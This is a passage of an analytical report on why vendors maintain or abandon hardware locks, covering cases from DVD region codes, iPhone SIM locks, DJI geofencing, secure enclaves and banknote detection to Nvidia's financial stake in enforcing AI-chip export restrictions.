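### DVD region codes

A DVD's region code assigns the disc to one of six parts of the world, and a player sold in one region is supposed to refuse discs from the others. Film studios wanted this because they released films at different times and prices in different countries. Without region codes, a disc already on sale in the United States could compete with cinemas still showing the film abroad, as the teaching site Living Economics explains. The code came out of years of negotiation among studios, electronics makers and computer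 firms, according to a UW-Madison Communication Arts blog post. Geist (2006), in *30 Days of DRM*, objected that region coding had nothing to do with copyright as lawyers traditionally understood it, since it stopped people from using discs they had bought legitimately.

Player makers had a reason to leave the lock out. As an invented example, suppose a factory earns $5 on each player, and a region-free model sells 110 units where a locked one would sell 100. The factory gains $50. If each of the 110 owners then imports one film a year, and the studio earns $4 less on each import, the studio loses $440 a year. The factory still profits from leaving the lock out because it doesn't bear that loss.

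The studios influenced player makers mainly through a licence. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, noted that the DVD Copy Control Association in California required player makers around the world to include region control. The regulator was investigating whether Australians paid more for DVDs as a result.

The licence gave makers a reason to include a region lock, but little reason to make it effective. Many players left the factory locked but had a hidden setting that turned the lock off, and shops openly advertised them as multi-region. Like the sham lock in the earlier example, these locks satisfied the licensor on paper without costing the maker sales. The cheapest players had no region lock, according to Living Economics.

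The studios then tried to rely less on player makers. From 2000, the licensing rules required computer DVD drives to store the region in the drive itself and allow only a few changes. Late that year, two studios also began adding a check to some of their American discs to stop them from playing on region-free machines. Manufacturers soon sold players that bypassed the check.

It isn't clear how many customers region-free players won. *Erickson, Perez and Sinha (2017)*, Copyright Evidence's summary of a study of DVD-player prices, reports that playing discs from several regions had a "moderately significant" effect on price in the sample, yet buyers on Amazon did not appear to value it. They paid about $19 more for players that could handle newer file formats. But prices may understate the appeal of region-free playback. If the feature costs a factory almost nothing and most competitors offer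 it, no maker can charge extra for it, but one that leaves it out could still lose sales.

The region lock also partly worked, even though it was easy to avoid. Most people buy films in local shops and never try to play a foreign disc, and Living Economics argues that a lock some people bypass can still protect profits. Studios later needed it less because they began releasing films worldwide at nearly the same time. Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format introduced in 2016, has no region codes.

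### SIM locks and Apple's share of the phone bill

A SIM lock ties a phone to one mobile network. Carriers wanted these locks because they often sold phones below cost and earned the money back through monthly bills, so they could lose money if a customer took a subsidised phone to a rival network. The handset maker had already received its money by then.

Handset makers built carrier locks into their phones because carriers were their biggest customers. A carrier that ordered a million phones could make a lock a condition of the order, which gave it more direct influence than film studios had over a DVD-player factory. But the carrier could not easily make the lock strong. In the early 2000s, market stalls and websites sold unlocking codes for many popular phones for a few pounds.

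The first iPhone gave Apple a financial reason to enforce the carrier lock. When the phone launched in June 2007, AT&T was the only US carrier allowed to sell service for it, and AT&T paid Apple a share of each subscriber's monthly bill. Apple therefore lost future income whenever a buyer unlocked the phone and used another network. Analysts' estimates of the payments varied widely. One well-known estimate was $18 a month, or $432 over a two-year contract.

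Unlocking brought Apple some extra sales, particularly from people in countries where the iPhone was not yet available. If Apple made $150 on each phone, it gained $150 from each unlocker who would not otherwise have bought an iPhone and lost $432 on each one who would otherwise have joined AT&T. On those figures, unlocking hurt Apple overall if more than about 26% of unlockers would have joined AT&T.

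Apple acted as if unlocking was costing it money. In September 2007 it warned that unlocking could leave iPhones permanently unusable after the next software update, and the update it released that week disabled many unlocked phones. A month later Apple estimated that buyers had intended to unlock 250,000 of the first 1.4 million iPhones sold. It then stopped accepting cash for iPhones and limited each customer to two.

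In 2008 Apple gave up its share of the monthly bill, and AT&T instead paid a subsidy on each new iPhone. Unlocking now mostly threatened AT&T, which protected itself by making buyers sign a contract in the shop and charging them for leaving early. Apple still closed the flaws that unlocking tools relied on, although hackers kept finding new ones. Apple had its own reason to repair these flaws, because many of the same tools let owners install software from outside the App Store, which had opened in July 2008. The repairs therefore don't show that a contract with a carrier was enough to keep a vendor working on a lock.

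Later attackers targeted the carrier instead of the phone. US prosecutors charged Muhammad Fahd with paying employees at an AT&T call centre in Washington state to unlock phones and plant malicious software on the company's network, and a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2021. Between 2012 and 2017 the scheme unlocked about 1.9 million phones and cost AT&T just over $200 million, or roughly $106 per phone. AT&T benefited from the lock and, by then, also decided which phones to unlock, so attackers could get around the lock by bribing its staff.

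### Why did DJI give up its drone flight limits?

Some locks protect people who have no contract with the vendor. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. Its drones compared their GPS position with a stored map and would not fly into certain areas, such as airspace around airports. Airlines and the public benefited, while DJI paid to run the system and dealt with frustrated customers.

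No law required DJI to restrict where its drones flew, unlike the anti-theft locks that some US states later ordered phone makers to include. But DJI had something to lose if its drones could fly anywhere. After one crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, DJI blocked flights in the Washington area, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. A few more such incidents might have led to rules that shrank the whole market.

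When DJI announced a revised geofencing system in 2015, Brendan Schulman, then a policy executive at the company, called strict geofencing "the wrong approach" in most instances. DJI wanted to help pilots make informed decisions, but it kept firm restrictions around the most sensitive sites.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced the no-fly zones on most of its drones in the United States with warnings that pilots could ignore. It had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France a year earlier, and was extending it to the rest of the European Union that month (DJI, 2025).

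DJI said the pilot should be responsible for flying legally. It added that regulators had never made geofencing compulsory and had chosen other measures, such as Remote ID, which requires a drone to broadcast its identity. Many pilots who already had permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration still had to ask DJI to unlock the area. In Hollister's interview, *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, estimated that half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection might need both approvals. Police and firefighters had lost time in emergencies, though DJI could not point to a specific death or injury that a delay had caused.

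A person had to review every application, and DJI tried to answer within an hour at any time of day. Welsh said the burden on its staff had been "growing exponentially" but denied that saving money was a focus of the decision. He compared geofencing to a car that refuses to enter certain places, and thought drivers would complain or switch to another brand. Rival drone makers did not have to impose the same limits, so DJI was likely to lose customers who objected.

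Critics were suspicious of the timing. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, noted that the announcement came 10 days after the Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones. A small DJI drone had also just damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. DJI denied any political motive, and the earlier change in Europe supports its account. Geofencing might not have prevented the collision, because the aircraft seems to have been outside the temporary no-fly areas when it hit the drone.

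The safety criticism is harder to dismiss. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported that Schulman, who had since left DJI, warned that the change could have a large effect on pilots who know little about airspace rules. According to AVweb, an Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study of 192 drone flights near Daytona Beach airport in 2018 found that geofences did little to deter pilots if they only issued warnings or imposed restrictions that pilots could easily override. The sample was small, but the study compared the kinds of geofence at issue in 2025.

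ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, predicted more flights into protected airspace after the change but had no data from that period. Its sensors had recorded a suspicious flight over a federal prison and a county jail in Indiana while the old system was still in place, so the limits had not kept everyone out. DJI said it had seen no evidence of increased risk in Europe but published no figures.

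Welsh rejected the suggestion that regulators had left geofencing optional because DJI already provided it. He thought it unfair to worry about DJI's drones if American or French ones could fly anywhere. His complaint is reasonable, but voluntary locks are weak for the same reason. The company that includes one accepts a disadvantage that its competitors avoid, and can remove the lock when the benefit no longer seems worth it.

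DJI's benefit from limiting its own drones had probably shrunk. In 2013 a voluntary limit could reassure a government that had not yet written drone rules. By 2025 regulators had their own rules, and US lawmakers wanted to ban DJI for reasons unrelated to flight safety. In December 2025 the FCC (2025), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made drones to a list that blocks approval of new models but does not affect those it had already authorised.

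### Who bears the risk of a physical attack on a server?

Companies that rent computers in the cloud have to trust whoever runs the machines. Chipmakers sell a partial remedy called a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX. Intel and AMD also sell versions that protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia offers something similar for its AI chips.

In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these systems: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a cheap device connected to the server's memory. The first two worked only on an older type of memory. Schneier (2025) reported in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail worked on the newer type too and took about three minutes, though the attacker also had to control the machine's operating system. TEE.fail affected Nvidia's systems indirectly. The researchers told SecurityWeek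 that an Nvidia chip relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor to prove to customers that it is genuine and secure, so breaking the processor's protection undermines that proof.

The vendors replied that they had never promised to stop this kind of attack. Intel repeated its view in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for the same reason. SecurityWeek reported that Intel had responded to Battering RAM by urging customers to protect their machines physically, and that the independent researchers behind the attack had confirmed that software and firmware updates could not fix the flaw.

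There are good reasons to draw the line there. Large data centres have guards, cameras and locked cages, and most attackers are nowhere near the building. Better protection would also reduce performance. Intel's early version of SGX checked whether anyone had tampered with protected memory or replaced it with an old copy, but could protect only 128 megabytes at first. Intel gave up some of those checks so that the server version launched in 2021 could protect up to 512 gigabytes per processor. Many customers would probably have made the same choice.

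But a guard employed by the cloud company does not protect a customer from the cloud company. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these systems are supposed to address. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all disclose, though not prominently, that their protections exclude physical attacks. In the same article, HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, said that vendors keep selling the features for uses they can't support and that customers often don't know what they are getting.

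Excluding physical attacks from a processor's security promises fits the risk faced by the chipmaker and the cloud operator better than the risk faced by the operator's customers. The operator buys the processors and controls the building, but if an employee attaches a device to a server, the customer's data leaks, and the chipmaker has already said it made no promise about such attacks. Operators and chipmakers may lose business if customers stop trusting the technology, but vendors have kept selling it after repeated breaks, which suggests that they have little to lose. The risk is greatest for users of networks in which strangers run the machines, as in some cryptocurrency projects, because there may be no one trustworthy guarding the hardware.

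AMD's later conduct suggests that its decisions to fix flaws depend on cost as well as on the limits of its security promise. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another flaw that fell outside the promise because it required physical access. AMD fixed it as an extra precaution and had begun releasing new firmware nine months before it published the notice. Sending out firmware is cheap, whereas closing the memory flaw would probably mean redesigning processors. A vendor with a modest stake would release the firmware but refuse to redesign the processors.

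The same exclusion would be much more serious for a lock that has to work against the chip's owner, such as a location check on an exported AI chip.

### Why has banknote detection lasted?

Some locks remain strong and in use even when the company that enforces them is not the one that benefits. Since the 1990s, many colour copiers have refused to copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, whose work on pay-television cards appears above, noticed that some copiers reacted to a small pattern of five circles on many countries' notes. Image-editing programs later adopted a separate system for detecting banknotes, which Adobe added to Photoshop in 2003 without telling customers. They discovered it when the program refused to open pictures of money.

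Central banks had asked for image programs to detect pictures of money, and an international group of them developed the software and supplied it to companies, which adopted it voluntarily. Some of Adobe's customers complained that designers have lawful reasons to work with such pictures and that a program should not restrict what they open. Adobe kept the detection, and Photoshop still has it more than 20 years later.

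Photoshop's block on copying banknotes has probably lasted largely because it costs Adobe little. Central banks paid to develop the system and decide which notes carry the patterns it detects, so Adobe only has to build a finished component into its program. DJI, by contrast, had to maintain maps of restricted areas and pay staff to consider requests from people with permission to fly there. Photoshop has no equivalent process for people with permission to copy banknotes, who can instead ask a central bank for approved images.

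The detection also loses the vendor almost no sales. Photographers rarely need to edit banknotes and are unlikely to switch programs over it. Other major companies adopted the same system, so a customer who did object had fewer alternatives. Region-free DVD players, by comparison, offered something that many ordinary buyers could use. A copier maker that left the detection out would mainly attract counterfeiters, who are few and bad for its reputation, and it might encourage governments to make detection compulsory. The maker may therefore benefit slightly from including the detection, which is enough reason to keep it when it costs so little.

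Vendors have also rarely had to defend banknote detection. A counterfeiter who can't use Photoshop can use a program without the detection, so there is little reason to spend months attacking Adobe's version or to publish a way around it. Banknote detection is therefore a poor guide to how vendors would behave if a lock came under heavy attack and needed repeated repairs.

The survival of the lock that makes copiers and printers refuse banknotes doesn't prove that it stops much counterfeiting. In the United States, notes made on inkjet and laser printers rose from less than 1% of the counterfeit money that authorities recovered in 1995 to nearly 60% in 2013. But printers became much cheaper and better over that period, and nobody can count the people who gave up when a copier refused their banknote. Central banks can accept a lock that stops only casual attempts because they also rely on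 watermarks, special paper and raised printing, which home printers reproduce badly.

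## Can the effect of vendor effort be separated from technology and attackers?

Comparing Adobe with Nintendo is a poor way to judge the effect of vendor incentives, because far more people wanted to beat the Wii's lock than Photoshop's banknote detection. Hackers got past the Wii's lock about a month after launch, while Adobe has kept banknote detection in Photoshop since 2003, even though Nintendo had far more to lose.

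The general problem is confounding, which occurs when one factor influences both a supposed cause and its effect. The value of what a lock protects influences the vendor's effort, but it also attracts attackers:

```
                 ┌─► vendor stake ────► enforcement effort ──(+)─┐
value behind ────┤                                               ├─► durability
the lock         └─► attackers' gain ─► attack effort ──────(−)──┘

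strength of technology ──(+)──► durability
strength of technology ───────► enforcement effort
earlier break ────────────────► enforcement effort
```

A plus sign marks an influence that lengthens a lock's life, and a minus sign marks one that shortens it. Technology also affects vendor effort, since a vendor has more reason to spend on a lock it can hope to defend. An earlier break affects effort too, because companies often improve their security only after an attack.

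Suppose that a lock would last two years on its own, each unit of vendor effort adds a year, and each unit of attacker effort takes a year away. A valuable lock gets four units of each and lasts two years. A less valuable one gets one unit of each and also lasts two years, so vendor effort seems to make no difference. Differences in technology can instead make vendor effort look more important than it is. Suppose a strong design starts at five years and gets four units of vendor effort, a weak one starts at two years and gets one unit, and attackers spend two units on each. The locks last seven years and one year. Vendor effort accounts for three of the six extra years, but a comparison that ignored the designs would attribute all six to it.

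Researchers who study ordinary company security have the same difficulty. Woods and Böhme explain in *SoK* how simple statistics can link higher security spending, and even installing updates, with more break-ins. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues found that, among 993 Israeli firms, those with more security measures reported more incidents. This happened because many firms buy protection after an attack and attractive targets buy more of it.

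To get around this, they used a government directive from June 2017, which had changed firms' precautions before the incidents happened. Firms that had fully implemented it used 15.8 of the 20 measures in the survey on average, and 42% had handled an incident in the past year. Firms that knew of the directive but had not fully implemented it used 14.7, and 49% had handled an incident. Dividing the 7-point difference in incident rates by the 1.1 extra measures gives a rough estimate of 6 percentage points less risk per measure. Their full analysis also allowed for size, industry and internet use. For large firms that used cloud services, going from 13 measures to 18 cut the risk from 81% to 58%, nearly 5 points per measure.

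Firms that follow a government guide of more than 140 pages may be careful in other ways the survey missed, which would make the measures look more effective than they are. The survey also counted failed attacks as incidents. Even so, the correction reversed the sign of the result, so a raw comparison of hardware locks could easily have the wrong sign too.

### The historical cases side by side

A dagger (†) marks a cell that rests on judgement instead of a documented date, figure or action.

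| Lock | Vendor stake | Who benefits | Observable effort | First public break | Response | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirecTV's H card | Large | DirecTV | Replaceable cards, updates by satellite, investigators | About 1997† | 63 updates, a disabling signal, then new cards | Replaced in 2002 |
| PlayStation 3 copy protection | Large | Sony, publishers | Signed software, hypervisor | 2010 | Removed Linux, issued updates, sued | Sony could not fully repair it |
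| Wii copy protection | Large† | Nintendo, publishers | Checked programs only on installation | About a month after launch | Repeated updates, revised hardware | Many consoles stayed open |
| Xbox One copy protection | Large | Microsoft, publishers | Processor designed around the lock | March 2026 | No repair possible on affected consoles | Outlasted the console's main sales years |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Small in 2021, near zero by mid-2022† | Gamers, Nvidia's mining-card sales | Signed firmware, revised cards | March 2021, through Nvidia's own driver | Repairs, then none | Removed in October 2022 |
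| Nvidia's virtual-GPU licence | Large† | Nvidia | Licence checks, later hardware support | 2021, after about eight years | Nvidia had already changed the design | Still in use on newer cards† |
| Nvidia's video-encoding limit | Small† | Nvidia | A check in the driver | About 2018 | Raised the limit | Much looser |
| DVD region codes | Zero or negative for player makers† | Film studios | Often a lock with a hidden off switch | By about 1999† | Studios added checks to discs | Absent from Ultra HD Blu-ray |
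| DJI's flight limits | Small, mainly fear of regulation† | Air travellers, the public | Maps, staff who handled requests | Unclear | Extra zones after a 2015 crash | Mostly replaced by warnings by 2025 |
| Photoshop's banknote detection | Near zero† | Central banks, the public | Includes a free component | About January 2004 | No known repair† | Still in Photoshop |

The locks in which vendors had a large stake lasted from a month to more than 12 years before the first public break. The response column fits the incentive account much better than these times do. DirecTV, Sony and Nintendo kept fighting attackers for years after their locks were broken, while Nvidia did little to enforce its encoding limit and player makers left it to the studios to respond to region-free players.

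Seven of the ten vendor stakes carry a dagger, though, and it is hard to estimate a stake without being influenced by what the vendor did next. For example, Nvidia's neglect of the encoding limit makes the limit look unimportant, and that judgement then seems to explain the neglect. The table also covers only locks that people wrote about, so it would omit a dull lock that nobody attacked or one that failed unnoticed.

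### Comparisons that hold something constant

Console makers' region locks and copy protection come closest to a controlled comparison within one firm, because both locks were in the same machine and the same company could update them. The makers gave up the region lock, which protected much less royalty per game, and kept defending copy protection. This is decent evidence that vendors put more effort into locks that protect more revenue, although region locks were also becoming less useful. It can't show that effort makes a lock last, because the makers removed the region lock themselves.

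Nvidia's limit on video encoding is a similar case. Techgage called unlimited encoding one of the lesser-known perks of Nvidia's workstation cards, which suggests few people bought those cards for it. People had already modified the driver to get around the limit when Nvidia raised it from two streams to three. Nvidia allowed five in March 2023, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Enables More Encoding Streams on GeForce Consumer GPUs* (2023), and vMix's *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes* reports 12 with a December 2025 driver. Nvidia kept its virtual-GPU licences, which earned it more. But changing a driver check is much easier than getting round hardware support, so the two locks differ in technology as well as in value.

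Following one lock through a change in the vendor's stake keeps the technology nearly the same. There are three such cases, and in each of them something else changed at about the same time:

- Apple gave up its share of AT&T's phone bills in 2008 but kept repairing iPhone flaws, because the App Store had given it a new reason to.
- NDS agreed in 2004 to bear the cost of replacing DirecTV's cards, just after its parent company had bought a stake in DirecTV.
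- Nvidia stopped repairing its mining limiter as mining faded, but by then the repairs had also become harder.

Attacks on the PlayStation 3 can be compared before and after Sony removed Linux, since Sony's stake in game royalties stayed much the same. But the comparison does not clearly support Steil's view that the removal led to the break. A company selling a device that ran copied games broke the console first, in August 2010, and Steil conceded in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that piracy seemed to be a key motive. Several readers replied that hackers had wanted piracy all along. One doubted that anyone could have developed and marketed the device in the four months since Sony removed Linux from existing consoles, although Sony had dropped it from new ones almost a year before the device appeared.

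Another check is to compare rivals that face the same demand. Sony and Microsoft both launched consoles in 2013 and earned royalties on games, yet hackers needed about three years to break the PlayStation 4 and more than 12 to break the Xbox One's hardware defences. A difference in financial stakes is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Better engineering at Microsoft would explain it more easily, as would less interest from attackers because the Xbox One's exclusive games were also on Windows.

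AMD and Nvidia also faced the same miners in 2021, but AMD built no mining limiter whose durability anyone could compare with Nvidia's.

The cleanest comparison comes from bank card fraud, not hardware locks. CyBOK's *Security Economics* describes how US banks had to refund disputed card transactions, while British banks could often blame the customer for being careless with a PIN. British customers suffered more fraud per head. Banks in both countries did similar work and faced similar criminals, and the rules on who paid were set outside the banks. However, these are only two cases, and the countries may have differed in how people used cards or reported fraud. The comparison supports the idea that whoever bears the loss tries harder to prevent it, but it does not show how much effort helps when attackers are trying to break a particular device.

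### What else could explain the pattern?

Weak technology explains much of why hardware restrictions fail. Steil listed 13 devices released from 1999 to 2010 and saw a clear link between the quality of their security and how long it lasted. However, some devices on the list clearly don't fit this pattern. The iPad had signed and encrypted software but was hacked in a day, probably because it ran almost the same software as the iPhone, which hackers had been studying for three years.

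The GameCube, by contrast, had fairly weak security but lasted 12 months, three times as long as the original Xbox. Steil attributes this to hackers neglecting it until they had finished with the Xbox, a more powerful machine that came out at about the same time. A shortage of motivated attackers can therefore make weak security look strong. Such a shortage probably also helped protect the PlayStation 3 while Sony allowed Linux on it.

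Vendors may also invest mostly where they expect to succeed, in which case effort and durability would be correlated even where the effort added little. In the Gordon–Loeb model, the best choice can be to spend nothing on a very vulnerable system, and in the version that Lelarge plotted, the same is true of a system that is already very safe. An outsider who sees a vendor doing nothing can't tell whether it has little at stake, thinks the lock is hopeless or thinks the lock is good enough.

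After 2010, Sony may have had a lock that it could not realistically repair. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PlayStation 3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, a full repair would have made existing PlayStation 3 software unplayable, and hackers could have edited any list of exceptions. Sony had a lot at stake, so its incomplete repair doesn't show that it was indifferent. Failing to fix a flaw is much better evidence that a vendor has little at stake when the fix is easy than when it is hard.

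### Cases that count against the incentive account

Several locks failed quickly although their vendors had a lot to lose. The original Xbox's lock lasted four months and the Wii's about one. Hackers got into the first iPhone within 11 days, by Steil's count. Its carrier lock was later broken as a side effect, while Apple was earning a share of each customer's phone bill.

A supporter of the incentive theory can reply that these locks were technically weak, and that a larger stake leads to a stronger lock only when the technology is the same. That is a fair reading of the theory, but if every failure can be blamed on the technology, no failure can count against the theory. There would be evidence against it if vendors with a lot to lose often ignored cheap repairs, or if vendors with nothing to lose kept paying for expensive ones.

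DJI comes closest to the second of these. It earned nothing directly from its flight limits, yet paid to run them for more than a decade. Fear of strict regulation could explain this effort, but nobody measured that fear beforehand, so the case can't settle the question.

Photoshop's banknote detection is a lock that has survived as a feature even though Adobe seems to have had almost nothing at stake, but it has not stopped anyone determined. In December 2025, Ripps (2025) complained in *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* that the 2026 version had rejected a photograph of a receipt with some cash, and Adobe's staff confirmed that the detection was responsible. People had found ways around it within a week or so of the story breaking in January 2004, when Techdirt's *Image Software Currency Detector Pretty Much Useless* reported, probably with some exaggeration, that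 nearly everyone had worked out how to evade it. The detection still stops casual users, which is all that the security expert Bruce Schneier credited it with when he praised it in CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers*.

Central banks' effort also mattered more than Adobe's, because they paid to develop the detection. The Federal Reserve alone budgeted $2.9 million for research on deterring counterfeiters in its 2003 financial year, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Adobe said the detection slowed its program by a fraction of a second. When those who benefit from a restriction pay to develop it, the vendor's incentives no longer predict how much effort goes into it.

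Even Adobe may have had a small stake, since CBS News mentioned a formal European proposal to require such technology in all image software.

### What data would allow a real test?

A hazard model would suit this question. It estimates the chance that a lock breaks in a given month if it has survived until then. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) applied one to company data breaches, where records are sparse and firms under-report. The model can include locks that nobody has broken yet, which a list of famous breaks leaves out, but it needs many cases. If high effort halves the monthly risk of a break, half of the locks get high effort, and the locks are otherwise alike, the standard formula gives about 65 broken locks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A study would need more than that if the locks also differed in technology and attackers,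 and the table above has only ten locks.

Public dates can answer part of the question. William Volckmann used the unpredictable dates on which hackers cracked games protected by Denuvo, a software lock for PC games, to estimate how much revenue a crack costs. TechSpot reported that an early crack cut a game's revenue by about 20%, while one after 12 weeks cost almost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* adds that Volckmann saw little reason to keep the lock for longer than three months. These estimates directly measure the publisher's financial stake, which shrinks while the lock stays the same. If Denuvo's maker also disclosed how quickly it repaired cracks in a game's second week and its twentieth, researchers could see whether effort shrinks with the stake.

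Public dates are much less useful for measuring response times, because vendors and attackers often know of a break long before anyone publishes it. Suppose one vendor learns of a break privately in January, fixes it in June and sees the details published in July. It appears to have fixed the break before it happened. Another vendor learns of a break from the same July announcement and fixes it in August. It looks slower, although it took one month instead of five. A test therefore needs to know when the vendor first knew of the break and, ideally, when attackers first succeeded, but neither is easy to establish. EchoStar's opponents in court said that people had been posting weaknesses in its system for two years before the leak it sued over.

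Security budgets would be a direct measure of vendor effort only if companies separated spending on the lock from other security spending and recorded when they spent it. Without the dates, spending that rose after a break would look like spending that failed to prevent the break, as happened in the Israeli survey.

Contract terms could change vendor incentives from outside, as the directive did in Israel. A card supplier might pay for replacement cards under some contracts and charge for them under others, as NDS did with DirecTV before and after 2004. But comparing how long cards lasted under each kind of contract would mislead if operators demanded tougher terms after a breach. Comparing the periods just before and after renewal dates fixed years earlier would be safer, because a later breach could not have influenced those dates.

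Companies hold nearly all of this information and have little reason to release it. Courts and securities regulators required the disclosure of much of what outsiders know about the finances of these locks, including Wright's testimony on console losses and NDS's warning to investors about the cost of replacing cards.

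## What do AI chipmakers stand to lose or gain from export restrictions?

Nvidia publishes enough sales data for outsiders to estimate its stake in AI-chip restrictions before looking at how hard it enforces them. Under an export rule, Nvidia loses sales that would otherwise be legal. If a hardware lock enforces the rule, Nvidia also loses sales to smugglers, and perhaps to some lawful customers who object to the lock. The sales lost to the rule are much better documented, but Nvidia's reasons to defend or neglect a lock depend mainly on the sales it would lose because of the lock.

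### How much is China worth to Nvidia?

Nvidia's annual reports give its revenue from China, including Hong Kong. Its financial year ends in late January.

| Financial year | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's revenue from China roughly tripled in the two years after US controls began, partly because the company designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. Sales elsewhere grew faster, so China's share fell. These figures include gaming cards and are based on the customer's billing address, which may not be where the chips end up. In the 2025 financial year, Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but Nvidia said it shipped less than 2% there.

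In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders. H20 revenue fell by $4 billion the following quarter, but total data-centre revenue grew, as Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the *Q2 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*.

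The US government started issuing H20 licences in July 2025 and planned to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from the sales. Weeks later, it had still not published a regulation to put the plan into effect, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, thought the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if the politics allowed, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. In November 2025 she said that large orders "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

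The US then allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By August 2026, the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 chips each, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported. By then the Chinese government was limiting sales more than the US government was. It approved H200 imports case by case, and most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

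Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or 2.2% of its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. If the tariff applied to all of these sales, the government collected about $600 million. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

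Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no data-centre chip sales to China. Nvidia assumed the same in its August forecast and then made $2.4 billion of those sales, so the assumption is weak evidence of what it expects. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 licences for months, returned as chief executive on 23 November, so the halt may not last.

### Who gains from a diverted chip?

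Unlike a pirated game, a diverted AI chip earns its maker money. Nvidia records the sale when a server maker or distributor buys the chip, and it keeps the money wherever the chip goes next. If a Chinese military laboratory ends up using the chip, the harm falls on the public. In the Gordon–Loeb model's terms, nearly all of the loss is external, and the vendor may lose money by stopping diversion.

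At roughly $37,000 each, the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled over two years would have sold for about $17 billion, or around 5% of Nvidia's revenue over about the same period. Nvidia probably received less than that, because the $37,000 price comes from a smuggling deal and may include servers and resellers' mark-ups.

Smuggled chips may also help Nvidia, much as pirated software can help its publisher. They keep Chinese laboratories on CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that most AI developers use, and each additional user makes CUDA a safer choice for the others.

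Some newer contracts, however, give Nvidia a reason to prevent smuggling. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress described deals in which Nvidia guarantees neoclouds a minimum revenue and takes a share of what they earn above it. "We get paid twice," she said, once for the hardware and again from the rent. If a chip disappears from one of these data centres, Nvidia loses its share of the rent and may have to pay out on the guarantee. Apple had a similar reason to defend its carrier lock while it received part of each iPhone owner's phone bill. But these contracts cover only some neoclouds, and smugglers would presumably avoid a buyer whose accounts Nvidia inspects.

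### Does a blocked sale cost anything when chips are scarce?

How much a smuggler's order is worth to a chipmaker depends on whether someone else would buy the same chips. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make, a gross margin of 75%, which is close to Nvidia's. A front company orders 1,000 of them and Nvidia refuses.

| Nvidia's position | Profit if it sells | Profit if it refuses | Cost of refusing |
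|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity, with another buyer waiting | $22.5 million | $22.5 million | Nothing |
| Spare capacity, chips not yet made | $22.5 million | Nothing | $22.5 million |
| Chips already made that nobody else wants | $22.5 million | Loss of $7.5 million | $30 million |

In 2026 Nvidia was close to the first row of the table. Kress expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the next financial year and said that customers' forecasts implied faster growth, but that Nvidia could not get enough supply. She expected the shortage to last at least until that year ends in January 2028. In November Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% on the call where it disclosed the China halt, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. Older chips were also in demand, with some customers paying up to twice the original price to renew leases on Hopper chips, the generation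 that includes the H200.

The H20 was closer to the case in the third row, because Nvidia had built it for China. Even so, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China a few months after the write-down.

Refusing an order usually costs a chipmaker a little, even in a shortage. The next buyer needs a building and electricity for the chips, and Nvidia gives priority to customers whose sites and funding are ready, so a refusal may delay a sale. Nvidia also can't turn an unsold H200 into a Vera Rubin, its newest system, because the two use different manufacturing lines and memory. But these costs are small compared with losing the sale.

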